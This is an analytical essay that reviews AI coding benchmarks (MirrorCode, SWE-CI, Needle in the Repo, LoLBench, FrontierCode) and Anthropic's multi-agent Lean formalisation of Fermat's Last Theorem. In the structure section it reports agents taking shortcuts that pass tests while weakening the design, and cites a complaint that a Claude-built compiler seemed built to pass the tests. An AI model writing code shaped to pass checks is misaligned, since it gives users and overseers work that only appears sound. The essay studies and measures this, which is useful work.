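Epoch AI's main example is gotree, a toolkit for biologists who work with phylogenetic trees, which show how species or genes descend from common ancestors. The original has about 16,000 lines of Go and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251.

The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests. The remaining test checks an unusual case in a rarely used command that changes the dates attached to a tree. Epoch AI considers this result, MirrorCode's best known, near-perfect but acknowledges that it doesn't strictly solve the task, since the 100% rule requires passing every test.

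According to the results Clark quotes in *Import AI 466*, agents had at least one perfect run on 17 of the 25 programs and a run that scored above 99% on four more. Gotree must be one of those four. Agents struggled most with ruff, which checks and formats Python code, and also did badly on a mathematics package and a library that authenticates email.

A reader commenting on Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) objected that most of these programs are collections of simple, standard functions with little architecture. An agent could then write each function separately without making any hard design decisions. Gotree partly fits this description, since an agent can write many of its 40 commands one at a time. But all the commands work on trees, so choosing a poor way to store trees would cause problems throughout the program.

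Pkl, a configuration language that Apple released in 2024, is a better answer to the objection because the parts of an interpreter depend heavily on one another. Clark quotes Epoch AI as saying that Opus 4.7 rebuilt it, but The Decoder reports that no model solved any program in the benchmark's "Large" group. Both statements could be true if Pkl belongs to the "Medium" group, or if its rebuild also fell just short of perfect.

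A program's line count is a poor guide to how much design the task needs. Clark lists 87,000 lines for qsv_select, which selects and reorders the columns of a table, and 61,000 for Pkl, although interpreting a language is a far harder job. The 87,000 lines probably include the rest of the toolkit that qsv_select belongs to.

### Where "2 to 17 weeks" comes from

Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild gotree, but this estimate is not based on a measurement. In the podcast, which Epoch AI recorded before the full release, Adamczewski said MirrorCode's human times "are guesses" with no data behind them. He called his estimate for a program of similar size, which converts Markdown text into web pages, "extremely speculative".

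At 40 hours a week, the range of 2 to 17 weeks is 80 to 680 hours, so the agent took about 1/49 to 1/6 of the time a person would need. The range does not come from a sample of engineers, so its margin of error is unknown and the true figure could lie outside it.

The uncertainty matters because METR expresses progress in human time. Its "time horizon" is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In METR's original study, the time horizon doubled about every seven months. The high estimate for gotree is 8.5 times the low one, which is about three doublings, or almost two years of progress at that rate.

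Timing people would narrow the range, but it would be very expensive. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, says that METR's existing tasks took several researcher-years to time and that some of them still have no human time. If Epoch AI's range is right, timing five engineers on just one task, rebuilding gotree, would take 10 to 85 weeks of paid work in total.

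### What a larger budget changes

Many coding benchmarks limit each attempt to between $1 and $10, according to Epoch AI. The gotree run cost about 66 times as much as Opus 4.7's average ProgramBench task, which cost $3.81. But the ProgramBench agents nearly always ended their runs themselves, so a larger budget alone might not have helped them much. MirrorCode's visible tests give an agent a reason to use its budget.

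Axis of Ordinary's *Links for 2026-04-12* (2026) reproduces Epoch AI's summary of the first results. On the harder tasks, agents were still making progress when they reached their token limits, and Epoch AI thought Opus 4.6 would plausibly rebuild Pkl with a larger budget. Adamczewski guessed in the podcast that more tokens would let agents rebuild programs of up to about 100,000 lines, though he was very uncertain.

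Opus 4.7's later success with Pkl fits these predictions, but it may be due to the change of model from Opus 4.6 rather than the budget. Running the same model on the same program at several budgets would separate the two effects. Without such runs, a failure at the token limit shows only that the agent had not finished, and a longer run might have succeeded or stalled.

The longest run that Epoch AI describes was on one of the largest programs. It lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, with no human help. If The Decoder is right that every model failed on the Large group, the run probably didn't produce a perfect copy. It shows that an agent can keep working for weeks without supervision, but not how much of that work was useful.

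Time is also a rough measure of effort, because a model may generate text slowly or spend hours waiting for tests to finish. The 19-day run cost less than $6 an hour, while the gotree run cost about $18. Money is easier to compare, but models differ in price and in how they work. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5 on the same tasks, while Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Opus 4.1. A fixed dollar limit would therefore allow some models to do much more work than others.

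### The check for memorised code

MirrorCode's programs are open source, so the models have probably trained on the original code. To find out how much this affects the results, Epoch AI screened the programs for signs that models had memorised them and compared the findings with what the models could rebuild. Models rebuilt several programs that passed the screen, and failed to rebuild programs for which the screen found evidence of memorisation.

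Epoch AI reasonably concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results but may have contributed to them. Models rebuilt some programs that passed the screen for memorised code, so they can rebuild programs they have not memorised. They also failed on some memorised programs, which shows that remembering some of the code is not enough to reproduce everything a program does.

The same pattern could appear even if memorisation had a large effect. Suppose memorisation raised a model's chance of rebuilding a program from 50% to 70%. The model would still fail on about three in ten memorised programs and rebuild about five in ten of the others, which would match Epoch AI's description.

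Difficulty could also hide the effect of memorisation. Popular programs appear more often in training data, and many are large. A model might remember more of a popular program and still fail because there is more to build. A fair comparison would need memorised and unmemorised programs of similar difficulty, which is hard to arrange with only 25 programs.

A screen also cannot find everything a model has memorised. A model that does not reproduce code in response to one prompt may still do so in response to another, which is why OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench used many prompts. A program passes a screen when the screen finds too little evidence of memorisation, but the model may still have memorised some of its code.

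Epoch AI expects the abilities it measured to carry over to code that models have never seen. Programs whose source code had never been public would test this directly. MirrorCode has three private programs, but "private" means that Epoch AI has not released them as tasks. This stops AI companies from training on those tasks, but the programs' original source code may still have been in the training data.

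### Remembered designs and a change of language

A model can also remember the logic of code from its training data and reproduce it in different text, which text comparisons miss. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) call this "functional memorization" in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*. With gotree, a model might recall how the original represents a tree and divides work among its commands, then implement the same design in different code.

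To measure this kind of memory, a researcher has to compare what the model wrote with what it would have written if it had never seen the code. Meeus and colleagues set up such a comparison with Olmo-3-32B, whose training data is public. Outsiders can't do the same for Claude Opus 4.7, because they can't train a second copy of it with gotree's source code left out of the training data. Memory of similar programs is even harder to rule out. Several public programs convert Markdown into web pages, for example, and a model could borrow the design of any of them.

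MirrorCode also varies the language the agent must write in. With six languages, the 22 programs that Epoch AI has released make 132 tasks. Clark quotes Epoch AI as saying that Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both rebuilt gotree in several languages, for $100 to $400. As on ProgramBench, changing the language prevents the agent from copying memorised code directly, but not from translating it.

For its leaderboard, Epoch AI has agents rebuild each program in a common language, usually Go, and in Ada, which is used mainly in aviation and defence. Epoch AI calls Ada a "low-resource" language, meaning models have had relatively little Ada code to learn from. If an agent rebuilds a program in Go but not in Ada, it has probably understood what the program does and had trouble with the language.

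The leaderboard combines both languages in one score, which hides this difference. A model at 50% might have solved half the programs in both languages, or every program in Go and none in Ada. In the first case, the model would be limited by the programs themselves, and in the second, by its knowledge of Ada.

### Why the launch scores and the leaderboard differ

The Decoder reported that at the launch in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56%, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%. Epoch AI estimated that the best models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%, and only on simpler programs such as a calendar. It has since set up a regularly updated leaderboard, with models tested under different conditions, and warns that the leaderboard scores are not directly comparable with those in the paper.

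| | Paper | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | All 25 | The 15 in the Medium and Large groups |
| Languages | All six for Small and Medium programs | Two per program, usually Go and Ada |
| Tokens per attempt | 1 billion, except on Large programs | 10 billion |
| Time per attempt | No limit | 7 days |

These changes affect scores in different directions, so a model could rise or fall between the two lists without any change in its ability. Dropping the ten Small programs lowers scores, because every model at launch could reliably rebuild programs of that size. If Opus 4.7 had solved all ten every time and every program counted equally, its 56% would mean a solve rate of about 27% on the other fifteen. The larger token budget should raise scores on Medium programs, but the time limit would have stopped the 19-day run after its first week. The greater weight on Ada probably also lowers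 scores.

Epoch AI runs each of the leaderboard's 30 tasks three times, which gives 90 attempts per model. Repeating a task shows how reliable an agent is, but the score still depends on which fifteen programs the leaderboard uses.

The launch scores also cover only older models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares two models from September 2026 on an Epoch AI index of software-engineering benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 and GPT-6 Astra scored 164, although Astra led on Epoch AI's general index. These scores don't show what share of MirrorCode's programs either model can rebuild.

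### A METR researcher's reservations

METR had hoped that MirrorCode would supply the long tasks missing from its own test suite. LawrenceC, who works at METR, wrote in the comments on the LessWrong post that this had not gone as planned because MirrorCode's tasks did not closely resemble those in the suite, and agents seemed to have partly saturated the benchmark during its development.

Adamczewski agrees about saturation. He had expected MirrorCode to be very hard for AI, but models soon solved many of his team's early tasks. His colleague Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, argues that even a benchmark saturated on release is useful, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a measurement. This is a good reason to publish the results, but METR still lacks tasks hard enough to show where the best models fail.

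MirrorCode's tasks also differ from most programming work, so even a perfect score would be limited evidence of how well an agent does that work. Few programmers have a working copy of the program they need to write, along with hundreds of tests that specify its exact output. Programmers often have to find out what a customer wants, choose between conflicting requirements and decide when the result is good enough. MirrorCode's documentation and tests give the agent much of the information it needs. Clark overlooks this in taking MirrorCode as evidence that agents can "self-orient" in an unfamiliar program purely by observing its inputs and outputs.

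Burnham makes the narrower claim that MirrorCode shows what agents can build, up to a certain level of complexity, when given a precise specification or set of tests. They may do less well on work without such precision. Later in 2026, Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*), and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. Those results don't isolate programming, but they include the two models that led Epoch AI's general index at the time.

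## Whether an agent's design survives later changes

ProgramBench showed that agents put their code in fewer files than people do, but it did not show whether that code was harder to maintain. To test that, researchers have to change the requirements after the code is written.

### One edit or twelve

Suppose two agents each write a program for a shop that charges in dollars. Prices appear in twelve places, including the receipt and the invoice. The first program has one function that turns a number into text such as "$4.50", and all twelve places use it. The second program builds that text separately in each place. Both print the same prices, so both pass the same tests.

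The shop's country then adopts the euro. The first program needs one edit and the second needs twelve, and any place the agent misses will show the wrong currency. If an agent has a 95% chance of getting each edit right, and the edits are independent, it gets all twelve right only 54% of the time. A search for the dollar sign would find most of the twelve, but would miss a place where the program prints "USD".

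Which design is better also depends on the change. If a new tax rule required four decimal places only on invoices, the second program would need one simple edit, while the first would need an exception in its shared function. The result of such a test therefore depends on which changes the tester chooses.

### Up to twenty rounds on the same project

In *SWE-CI* (March 2026), Chen, Xu and colleagues took their changes from the history of real projects. They searched GitHub for Python projects with at least three years of active maintenance, more than 500 stars (users' bookmarks) and a set of tests. They then searched these projects' histories for stretches in which the outside libraries stayed the same, and kept the 100 longest that met their other conditions. Each task starts from an older version of a project, the base, and leads to a later one, the target. The real developers took an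 average of 233 days and 71 commits to get from one to the other.

Two agents, normally running the same model, share the work. The "architect" checks which of the target version's tests still fail, studies the code and writes up to five requirements in ordinary English. The "programmer" implements them. The tests then run again, and the architect writes the next list based on the changed code. The cycle repeats for up to 20 rounds, so a clumsy change in round 3 can still cause trouble in round 10.

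After each round, the agents get a progress score:

progress = (tests passed now − tests the base passes) ÷ (tests the target passes − tests the base passes)

If the base passes 100 tests and the target passes 150, a version that passes 120 scores 0.4. If a version passes fewer tests than the base, the formula divides the difference by the base's total instead, so a version that passes 90 scores −0.1.

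The final score, EvoScore, is a weighted average of the progress scores *a₁* to *aₙ*:

EvoScore = (γ*a₁* + γ²*a₂* + … + γⁿ*aₙ*) ÷ (γ + γ² + … + γⁿ)

When γ is greater than 1, later rounds count for more. Suppose one pair of agents scores 0.6 in each of three rounds, while another scores 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. With γ = 1, both get 0.6. With γ = 2, the second pair gets 0.77. This is meant to reward agents that write clean code, which may start slowly but can keep making progress. The choice of γ changed the ranking of the 18 models the team tested. For example, DeepSeek's models did relatively better when later rounds counted for more, and Kimi's did relatively worse.

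Most models caused at least one regression, meaning a test that passed before a change and failed after it, in more than three-quarters of the tasks. Only two models, both versions of Claude Opus, completed more than half of the tasks without a regression. Newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same company, so current models probably do better than those tested.

The risk of a regression in a single round is lower than these figures may suggest. An agent that avoids regressions in 93% of rounds would complete 20 rounds without one only about 23% of the time. A regression counts even if the agent repairs it in the next round. Human developers also break tests while they work, and Chen and colleagues give no human rate for comparison.

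EvoScore is also an indirect measure of design. If progress slows in the later rounds, the agents may have written code that is hard to extend, or they may have left the hardest tests until last. The agents also start from a structure that people designed, and the architect can see from the target's tests where the project is going, which a designer usually has to guess.

### Code that works but has the wrong structure

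Another approach is to inspect the code directly. For *Needle in the Repo*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 21 small C++ projects, each with a task that has a tempting shortcut. The shortcut works, but it weakens the program's modularity (its division into parts that can change separately) or another quality that makes code easier to maintain. An agent has to pass both hidden tests of what the program does and a hidden script that checks how the agent structured it.

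In one project, the agent extends a function called `add` to four kinds of number over three steps. In C++, it can write one general version, called a template, or a separate copy for each kind. Of 23 combinations of model and setup, 17 wrote separate copies. Their code passed every test but failed the structural check, because each new kind of number would need another copy.

Another project already has code that reads and validates search filters. The task is to let users type a filter on one line, such as "status=open, priority=3". The maintainable solution converts the line into the format the existing code uses, then runs the existing validation. The shortcut is to write a second validator, but then every new rule has to be added to both. None of the 23 combinations passed this task.

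Across all 483 attempts, 36.2% passed both the tests and the structure checks, and another 13.3% passed only the tests. About 27% of the working programs were therefore badly structured by this standard. However, the paper is inconsistent about the number of these failures. The text gives 64, but a table listing them by project adds up to only 32, which would lower the share to about 15%. By the text's count, three projects account for 48 of the 64, so the result depends heavily on them.

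The scripts also reject some code that a reasonable programmer might accept, such as four one-line copies of `add`, which do little harm. Another script checks for names such as `SortView` because the project already follows that pattern, so a sound solution with an unusual name could fail, as correct repairs did on SWE-bench. Even so, the basic finding is consistent with Lattner's complaint that parts of Claude's C compiler seemed built to pass the tests.

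The overall pass rate is less informative because the agents could read the projects but not run anything, and 8.7% of attempts did not compile. An agent in normal use would see the compile errors and could fix them.

### Fitting a human design into a large system

Large open-source projects often discuss a major change in writing before coding it. One Python proposal, for example, described how to replace the language's parser. *Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) turned 100 such proposals into tasks. The agent gets the proposal, which averages about 5,000 words, and the project as it stood before the change.

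The team chose projects with at least 50,000 lines of code. The developers' change had to cover at least 1,000 lines in at least ten files, and more than half of it had to be source code. The proposal had to predate the change and correspond to exactly one merged pull request, which had to include tests of the new behaviour. These rules exclude proposals that the community rejected and changes that took several pull requests, so some of the hardest redesigns are probably missing.

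The tasks are still far larger than those in SWE-bench. The average project has 2.4 million lines of code, and the average human solution changes about 5,500 lines in 65 files. The tests for new behaviour use only the program's public interfaces, so an agent can pass them with an internal structure different from the developers'.

Peng and colleagues tested 28 combinations of six models and five harnesses, with one attempt per task and no internet access. Claude Opus 5 had the best result, resolving 14% of tasks in each of two harnesses. The average was 3.4%. In Claude Code, Opus 5 passed 52.7% of the tests for new behaviour but completed only 26.3% of the proposals' sections, because a single failed test makes a section incomplete.

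It also failed 27% of the tests that had passed before it started. That figure pools the tests from all the tasks, so a few changes that stopped a large project from running could account for much of it.

The team used fixed rules and a language model to divide the blame for each failure among seven stages of work. About a third of the blame fell on finding the relevant code and just over a quarter on editing it. In nearly all the failures to find code, the agent had changed some of the right files and missed others. Planning mistakes accounted for only about 6%, but that figure depends on how planning is defined, since working out which parts of a system have to change is also planning.

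The comparison with human solutions may exaggerate the problem. Depending on the model and harness, agents changed 37% to 65% of the existing files that the developers had changed. An agent with a different but workable design would change different files, and some of the files it left unchanged would look like omissions.

In a second experiment, the team gave three agents a list of the files in the developers' solution and a description of its interfaces, and the agents resolved a much larger share of the tasks.

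| Agent | Proposal only | With the developers' file list and interfaces |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 14% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 3% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenCode | 1% | 17% |

The file list and interfaces contain much of the detailed design, so these gains suggest that agents have trouble working it out on their own. The interfaces also contain the exact names that the tests will use, which may explain some of the gain. Even with this help, the best agent failed two-thirds of the tasks.

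People supplied the high-level design in every LoLBench task, so the benchmark measures how well agents fit someone else's design into an existing system, but not whether they could have come up with it.

### How maintainers' standards become a score

SWE-CI tests what happens when a program changes, while FrontierCode relies on the judgement of people who maintain such programs. FrontierCode's maker, Cognition, sells a coding agent called Devin and trains its own coding models, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

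*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks that more than 20 open-source developers wrote for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The developers turned their standards into a list of criteria. Some are "blockers", and the developers would refuse a change that failed one. The others cover qualities such as readability and have different weights. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted total of the criteria it meets.

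The developers check these criteria in several ways:

- Hidden tests check what the program does. If the agent has chosen different names from the original, a language model adapts the tests to fit, which avoids a common fault of SWE-bench.
- The agent's own tests run on the old code, where they have to fail. A test that passes there would not have detected the problem.
- Automatic limits cover which files the agent may change and how many lines it may add.
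- A language model judges qualities such as style and readability.

One task asks for a LOG_WARNING function that prints warnings, and for the whole program to use it. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly. The output is the same for now, but if someone later changes LOG_WARNING to write to a file, only the first line of each of these warnings will reach the file. The maintainer had made this flaw a blocker, so the solution scored zero.

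No test of current behaviour can detect that design fault. The score of zero is harsh, though, because in a normal review the maintainer would probably ask for a small correction and the agent would probably make it. FrontierCode measures how often the first version is good enough, which is a stricter standard than whether an agent can produce acceptable code with guidance.

The authors also tried to cheat their criteria and to write valid solutions that the criteria would wrongly reject. Cognition claims 81% fewer grading errors than SWE-bench Pro, but SWE-bench Pro is easy to beat on that measure, and outsiders can't check the claim because the tasks are private.

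### Why FrontierCode's versions are not comparable

In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50, so its headline score depends on which set is reported.

Version 1.1 introduced a rule that a run scores zero if the agent consults an online source containing the solution, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. On 27 October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced tasks from 55% more projects, with 43% more blockers. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1. Cognition published scores on both versions for eight models, including these six.

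| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition's own model) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Scores fell between the two columns because the test became harder, not because the models got worse. The effect varied widely between models, so no fixed number of points converts one version's scores into the other's. Because the test became harder, the 11-point rise from Opus 4.8's 34.3% in June to Opus 5.5's 45.5% in October probably understates the improvement, but nobody can tell by how much without running Opus 4.8 on version 2.0. The table also leaves out newer models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi mentions in *AI #195*.

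Cognition's model fell from third place to sixth in the new version of the test, so that version does not seem to favour it. But Cognition chose the criteria that make the test hard, and it already believed, from its experience with Devin, that agentic software engineering was "far from solved". Epoch AI's scores are not an independent check because they come from Cognition's leaderboard.

Readers can also easily mistake the score for the share of solutions a maintainer would accept. An agent scores 45% if it clears the blockers on 50% of tasks and earns 90% of the points on those tasks, or if it clears them on 60% and earns 75% of the points. Cognition calculates the pass rate separately.

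### Whether agents need well-structured code

All of these standards come from people, but people may not maintain the code. Many rules of good structure exist because human programmers read slowly, forget details and change jobs. An agent can search a whole project in seconds, and twelve edits take it little more effort than one. Rašić has never read his browser's code, and he noticed no maintenance problems during the seven weeks in which Claude extended it.

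This objection works well against some of the criteria. Limits on the size of a change and rules about style mainly help human reviewers, so they matter less if nobody reads the code. Other criteria matter whoever maintains the code. For example, version 2.0 of FrontierCode checks whether an agent that fixes a bug also fixes the same bug elsewhere in the program, because users would still be affected by any instances left unfixed.

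LoLBench gives a reason to think that agents also benefit from good structure. Their most common failure was to find some of the relevant code and miss the rest, and a program that repeats the same logic in twelve places gives them more code to miss. This is an inference, because Peng and colleagues used well-maintained projects and did not compare them with badly structured ones.

Zhu and colleagues come closer to testing this, because in 11 of their 21 projects the agent has to build on its own earlier code. Agents passed 63.6% of the single-step tasks but only 28.1% of the multi-step ones. Some passed the early steps and then broke the program when they extended it. Poor structure could explain the drop, but so could the number of steps. If an agent had a 63.6% chance of getting each step right, it would complete three steps in a row about 26% of the time, even if its earlier code never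 made later steps harder.

The regressions in SWE-CI leave the same doubt, since an agent that makes many changes has many chances to break something. None of these four studies included the experiment that would settle the matter. It would use two versions of a program that behave identically, one with its logic in one place and the other with copies of that logic throughout. The same agent would make the same change to both versions many times, and the experimenter would compare the success rates and costs.

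The renaming experiment on SWE-bench used a similar method. Scores fell, which suggests that the way people write code affects how well agents work with it. But familiar names may help by triggering a model's memory of the project. A model has no memory of a new program, so a well-placed function there would have to help in some other way.

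## Planning among a thousand agents: Fermat's Last Theorem and a prototype operating system

In most of the large projects described so far, a person decided how the agents should share the work. Lin tried several arrangements before settling on planners and workers for Cursor's browser, and Carlini's sixteen agents claimed tasks under rules he had written. In November 2026, Anthropic left much more of the planning to the agents. It gave one lead agent 999 helpers, a shared database and 60 mathematical statements to prove, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

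### Turning a proof into code

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which was 129 pages long, in 1995. Formalising a proof means rewriting it as code in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step.

A Lean proof has to spell out steps that a textbook might skip as obvious, such as why two odd numbers add up to an even one. By definition, the two odd numbers can be written as 2*k* + 1 and 2*m* + 1, so their sum is 2*k* + 2*m* + 2, which equals 2(*k* + *m* + 1) and is therefore even. A research paper skips thousands of such steps and relies on earlier papers, most of which nobody has formalised.

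Mathematicians already knew that the theorem was true and why. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has a five-year grant to formalise it, said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the agents' success, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. He also called the success an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement". But nobody had worked out how to divide the formalisation among a team of agents, so the project is useful evidence about planning.

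Lean makes that kind of planning easier because it can check part of a plan in advance. Suppose an agent splits a theorem into two smaller statements, A and B. The agent can use "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, to prove that the theorem follows from A and B before anyone has proved either. Other agents can then work on A and B without reading each other's proofs. A planner that divides a browser into parts has no comparable way to confirm that the parts will fit together.

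Lean cannot check whether a statement means what its author intended. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* mentions agents on another platform that produced valid proofs of wrongly stated problems. Lean itself can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one, present in stable versions up to 4.33.1, that made Lean accept a bogus proof of the theorem.

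Anthropic guarded against both problems in its first formalisation. One outside tool confirmed that the theorem matched the version in Mathlib, the main library of Lean proofs, and a separate checker, nanoda, also accepted the proof.

### The early teams that lost track

That first formalisation ran from 7 to 17 August 2026, and Anthropic published it in September. Dozens of agents wrote about 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib. They ran on an internal model that Anthropic considers roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1.

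The agents followed a simplified version, by the mathematicians Darmon, Diamond and Taylor, of Wiles's argument. It assumes that a counterexample to the theorem exists and builds a particular curve from it. Most of the argument shows that this curve must correspond to a modular form, a highly symmetrical kind of function. Ribet's theorem then shows that the form would have to be of a type that does not exist, so there can be no counterexample.

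Several earlier attempts had failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. *Prove2Me* (2026), from Columbia University's DAPLab, adds that they lost track of which results depended on which and duplicated one another's work.

Anthropic then switched to Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng and his collaborators at Columbia had designed. Peng also works at Anthropic and directed the formalisation. The platform keeps a shared graph in which each entry, or "card", contains one statement and, eventually, its proof. Links connect each statement to the smaller ones it depends on, and they never form a loop, so no theorem can be used in its own proof.

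An agent could query the graph for unproved statements that were ready to work on, so it did not need to remember the whole project. Each card also had a description in ordinary English, which helped agents find results that others had already proved. Statements and proofs were in separate files, so many agents could work at once without editing the same file, and Lean had less to recompile after each change.

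The shared graph addressed the faults that had stopped the earlier teams, but Anthropic changed the harness at the same time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the graph's effect. The agents in the successful run also reused work from the failed attempts, which made up about 7% of the final proof excluding boilerplate, and adapted 106 files from two formalisation projects run by people.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* states that people wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. But they did set some priorities. For example, Peng told the agents to finish a theorem by the mathematician Barry Mazur soon. Choosing what to do next is part of planning, so the agents did not do all of the planning themselves.

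The agents also had to write most of the intermediate statements, and the final proof uses 29,511 theorems. The proof is not in a form that Mathlib's maintainers would accept, but Buzzard thinks such proofs are now robust enough for others to build on.

### Estimates that were weeks too long

According to Anthropic's timeline, on the morning of the fifth day the agents estimated in their shared plan that the rest of Mazur's theorem would take one to three weeks. That afternoon they shortened the estimate to between a few days and about a week. They finished the theorem at about 9:40 that evening.

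The agents also estimated in the plan that Ribet's theorem would take months, but they finished the whole proof by the eleventh day. They may have based these estimates on how long people would need. Estimates this far off are a poor guide to which tasks a team should start, postpone or abandon.

The agents were better at finding mistakes in the structure of the plan. One agent had labelled a lemma, a minor theorem used to prove a larger one, as a few days' work. Another noticed that the lemma's proof depended on Ribet's theorem, so the team could not finish the lemma separately, as the plan assumed. On the third day, an agent abandoned its approach to a proof after another agent showed that one of the claims in it was false.

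Agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false statements early. Claude chose most of the excerpts from its reasoning that Anthropic published, so they show that agents corrected such mistakes but not how often agents missed them.

### One lead and 999 helpers

For the November repeat, Anthropic removed Prove2Me and the researcher's guidance. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes the repeat as a "toy experiment" with an early version of that model. Each agent had its own virtual machine with Lean and Mathlib but no internet access. It could submit proofs to a shared project and read from and write to a shared database.

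Anthropic told the lead to split up the problem and assign the parts. It told the helpers to expect work from the lead and to ask if a task was unclear. The agents decided everything else about how to organise themselves.

Getting this far took several attempts. When Anthropic ran all the agents on one machine, memory, disk space or processing power ran out at about 100 agents, and it had to stop or restart more than half of the 100-agent runs. The 28.7 hours cover only the successful run, which used separate machines.

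The most detailed record of what the agents did comes from the Russian technology site iXBT, in *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа*.

| Stage of the run | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| First 10 minutes | The lead set up five database tables, for assignments, plans, notes, subtasks and finished work |
| Start of the proofs | The lead assigned 16 or 17 agents to each statement |
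| About 27 minutes | With three statements proved, the lead postponed 47 and moved almost all the helpers to the other ten |
| Next phase | The team proved those ten in about 70 minutes, then returned to the harder statements |
| Later | Helpers increasingly created and claimed their own subtasks without waiting for the lead |
| 28.4 hours | The team finished the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, the last major obstacle |
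| 18 minutes later | Lean accepted the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem |

The lead's crude first plan split 999 helpers equally among 60 statements, or 16.65 per statement, regardless of difficulty. The lead changed the plan after helpers reported that 47 statements looked too hard for the time available.

Proving the easy statements first makes sense when a team wants to prove as many as possible before time runs out, but it is riskier when the team needs all of them. The final theorem needed Langlands–Tunnell because the argument about modular forms starts from it. The lead assigned about 750 helpers to it only after the team had proved nearly everything else. An earlier start might have shortened the run, unless the helpers needed some of the easier results first.

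Those helpers divided Langlands–Tunnell into a tree of 2,418 subtasks, up to ten levels deep. When a piece was too large, they split it again, and other agents could then prove the smaller pieces in parallel. The lead didn't have to plan the whole tree in advance, because an agent that had studied one part could decide how to divide it.

The shared database made this practical for so many agents because it could handle changes from all of them at once. Lin's agents had delayed one another when they shared a single file. Lean also gave each subtask a clear finishing point, so a helper could pick up a proof without judging whether the previous one was good enough.

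One agent had earlier given the team less than a 1% chance of finishing Langlands–Tunnell. The team might have abandoned it based on that estimate, but the harness sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the remaining time, each encouraging it to keep going. The reminders may have kept the lead from stopping too soon, as some of Lin's agents did, so the run is weaker evidence that agents can decide for themselves when to persist.

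### What the agents received in advance

The 60 statements were the final theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it, so Anthropic had already divided the proof at the top level. It also supplied the definitions that the statements use and a one-sentence sketch of the classical route. Definitions in Lean are much like data structures in a program, because every later proof depends on them and a poor choice makes many proofs harder. The agents planned the smaller steps needed to prove the milestones, but had less of the overall design to work out.

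Anthropic also gave them 47 lemmas that the first team had proved. (These are not the 47 statements that the lead postponed. The matching number is apparently a coincidence.) The lemmas' tiny share of the 29,511 theorems isn't a reliable measure of how much work they saved, because a single lemma near the top of the graph can depend on thousands of others.

The second team used about 2 billion output tokens, a third as many as the first run, and its proof was about 1.9 million lines, a seventh as long. Those tokens would cost about $80,000 at the prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, while the first run's 6 billion would cost about $300,000 at the price of Fable 5.1. Neither sum includes input tokens. Better planning may explain some of the saving, but so may the newer model and the material Anthropic supplied.

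Fable 5.2 could also have learned from the first proof, or from a written explanation of it, during training if its training data was recent enough. Anthropic had the proof in August and put all of it on GitHub in September, along with the explanation. The agents could not download the proof during the run because they had no internet access.

The proof is much shorter than the original, so it can't be a complete copy, but the agents could still have remembered which routes worked. The estimate of less than 1% for Langlands–Tunnell is weak evidence against detailed recall, because a model that remembered that the first team had already proved the case the argument needs would probably have been more optimistic. A repeat with a model whose training ended before August 2026 would be a better test, especially without the 47 lemmas.

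### An operating system in eight days

On 9 November, Anthropic announced another Fable 5.2 project, in which an engineer asked the model to build a prototype operating system. Punto Informatico's *Claude Fable 5.2 progetta un sistema operativo completo* reports that the model started from an empty folder and coordinated more than 1,000 agents, which wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days. A brief iXBT report, *Claude Fable 5.2 создала с нуля операционную систему за восемь дней*, says the instructions were a short prompt.

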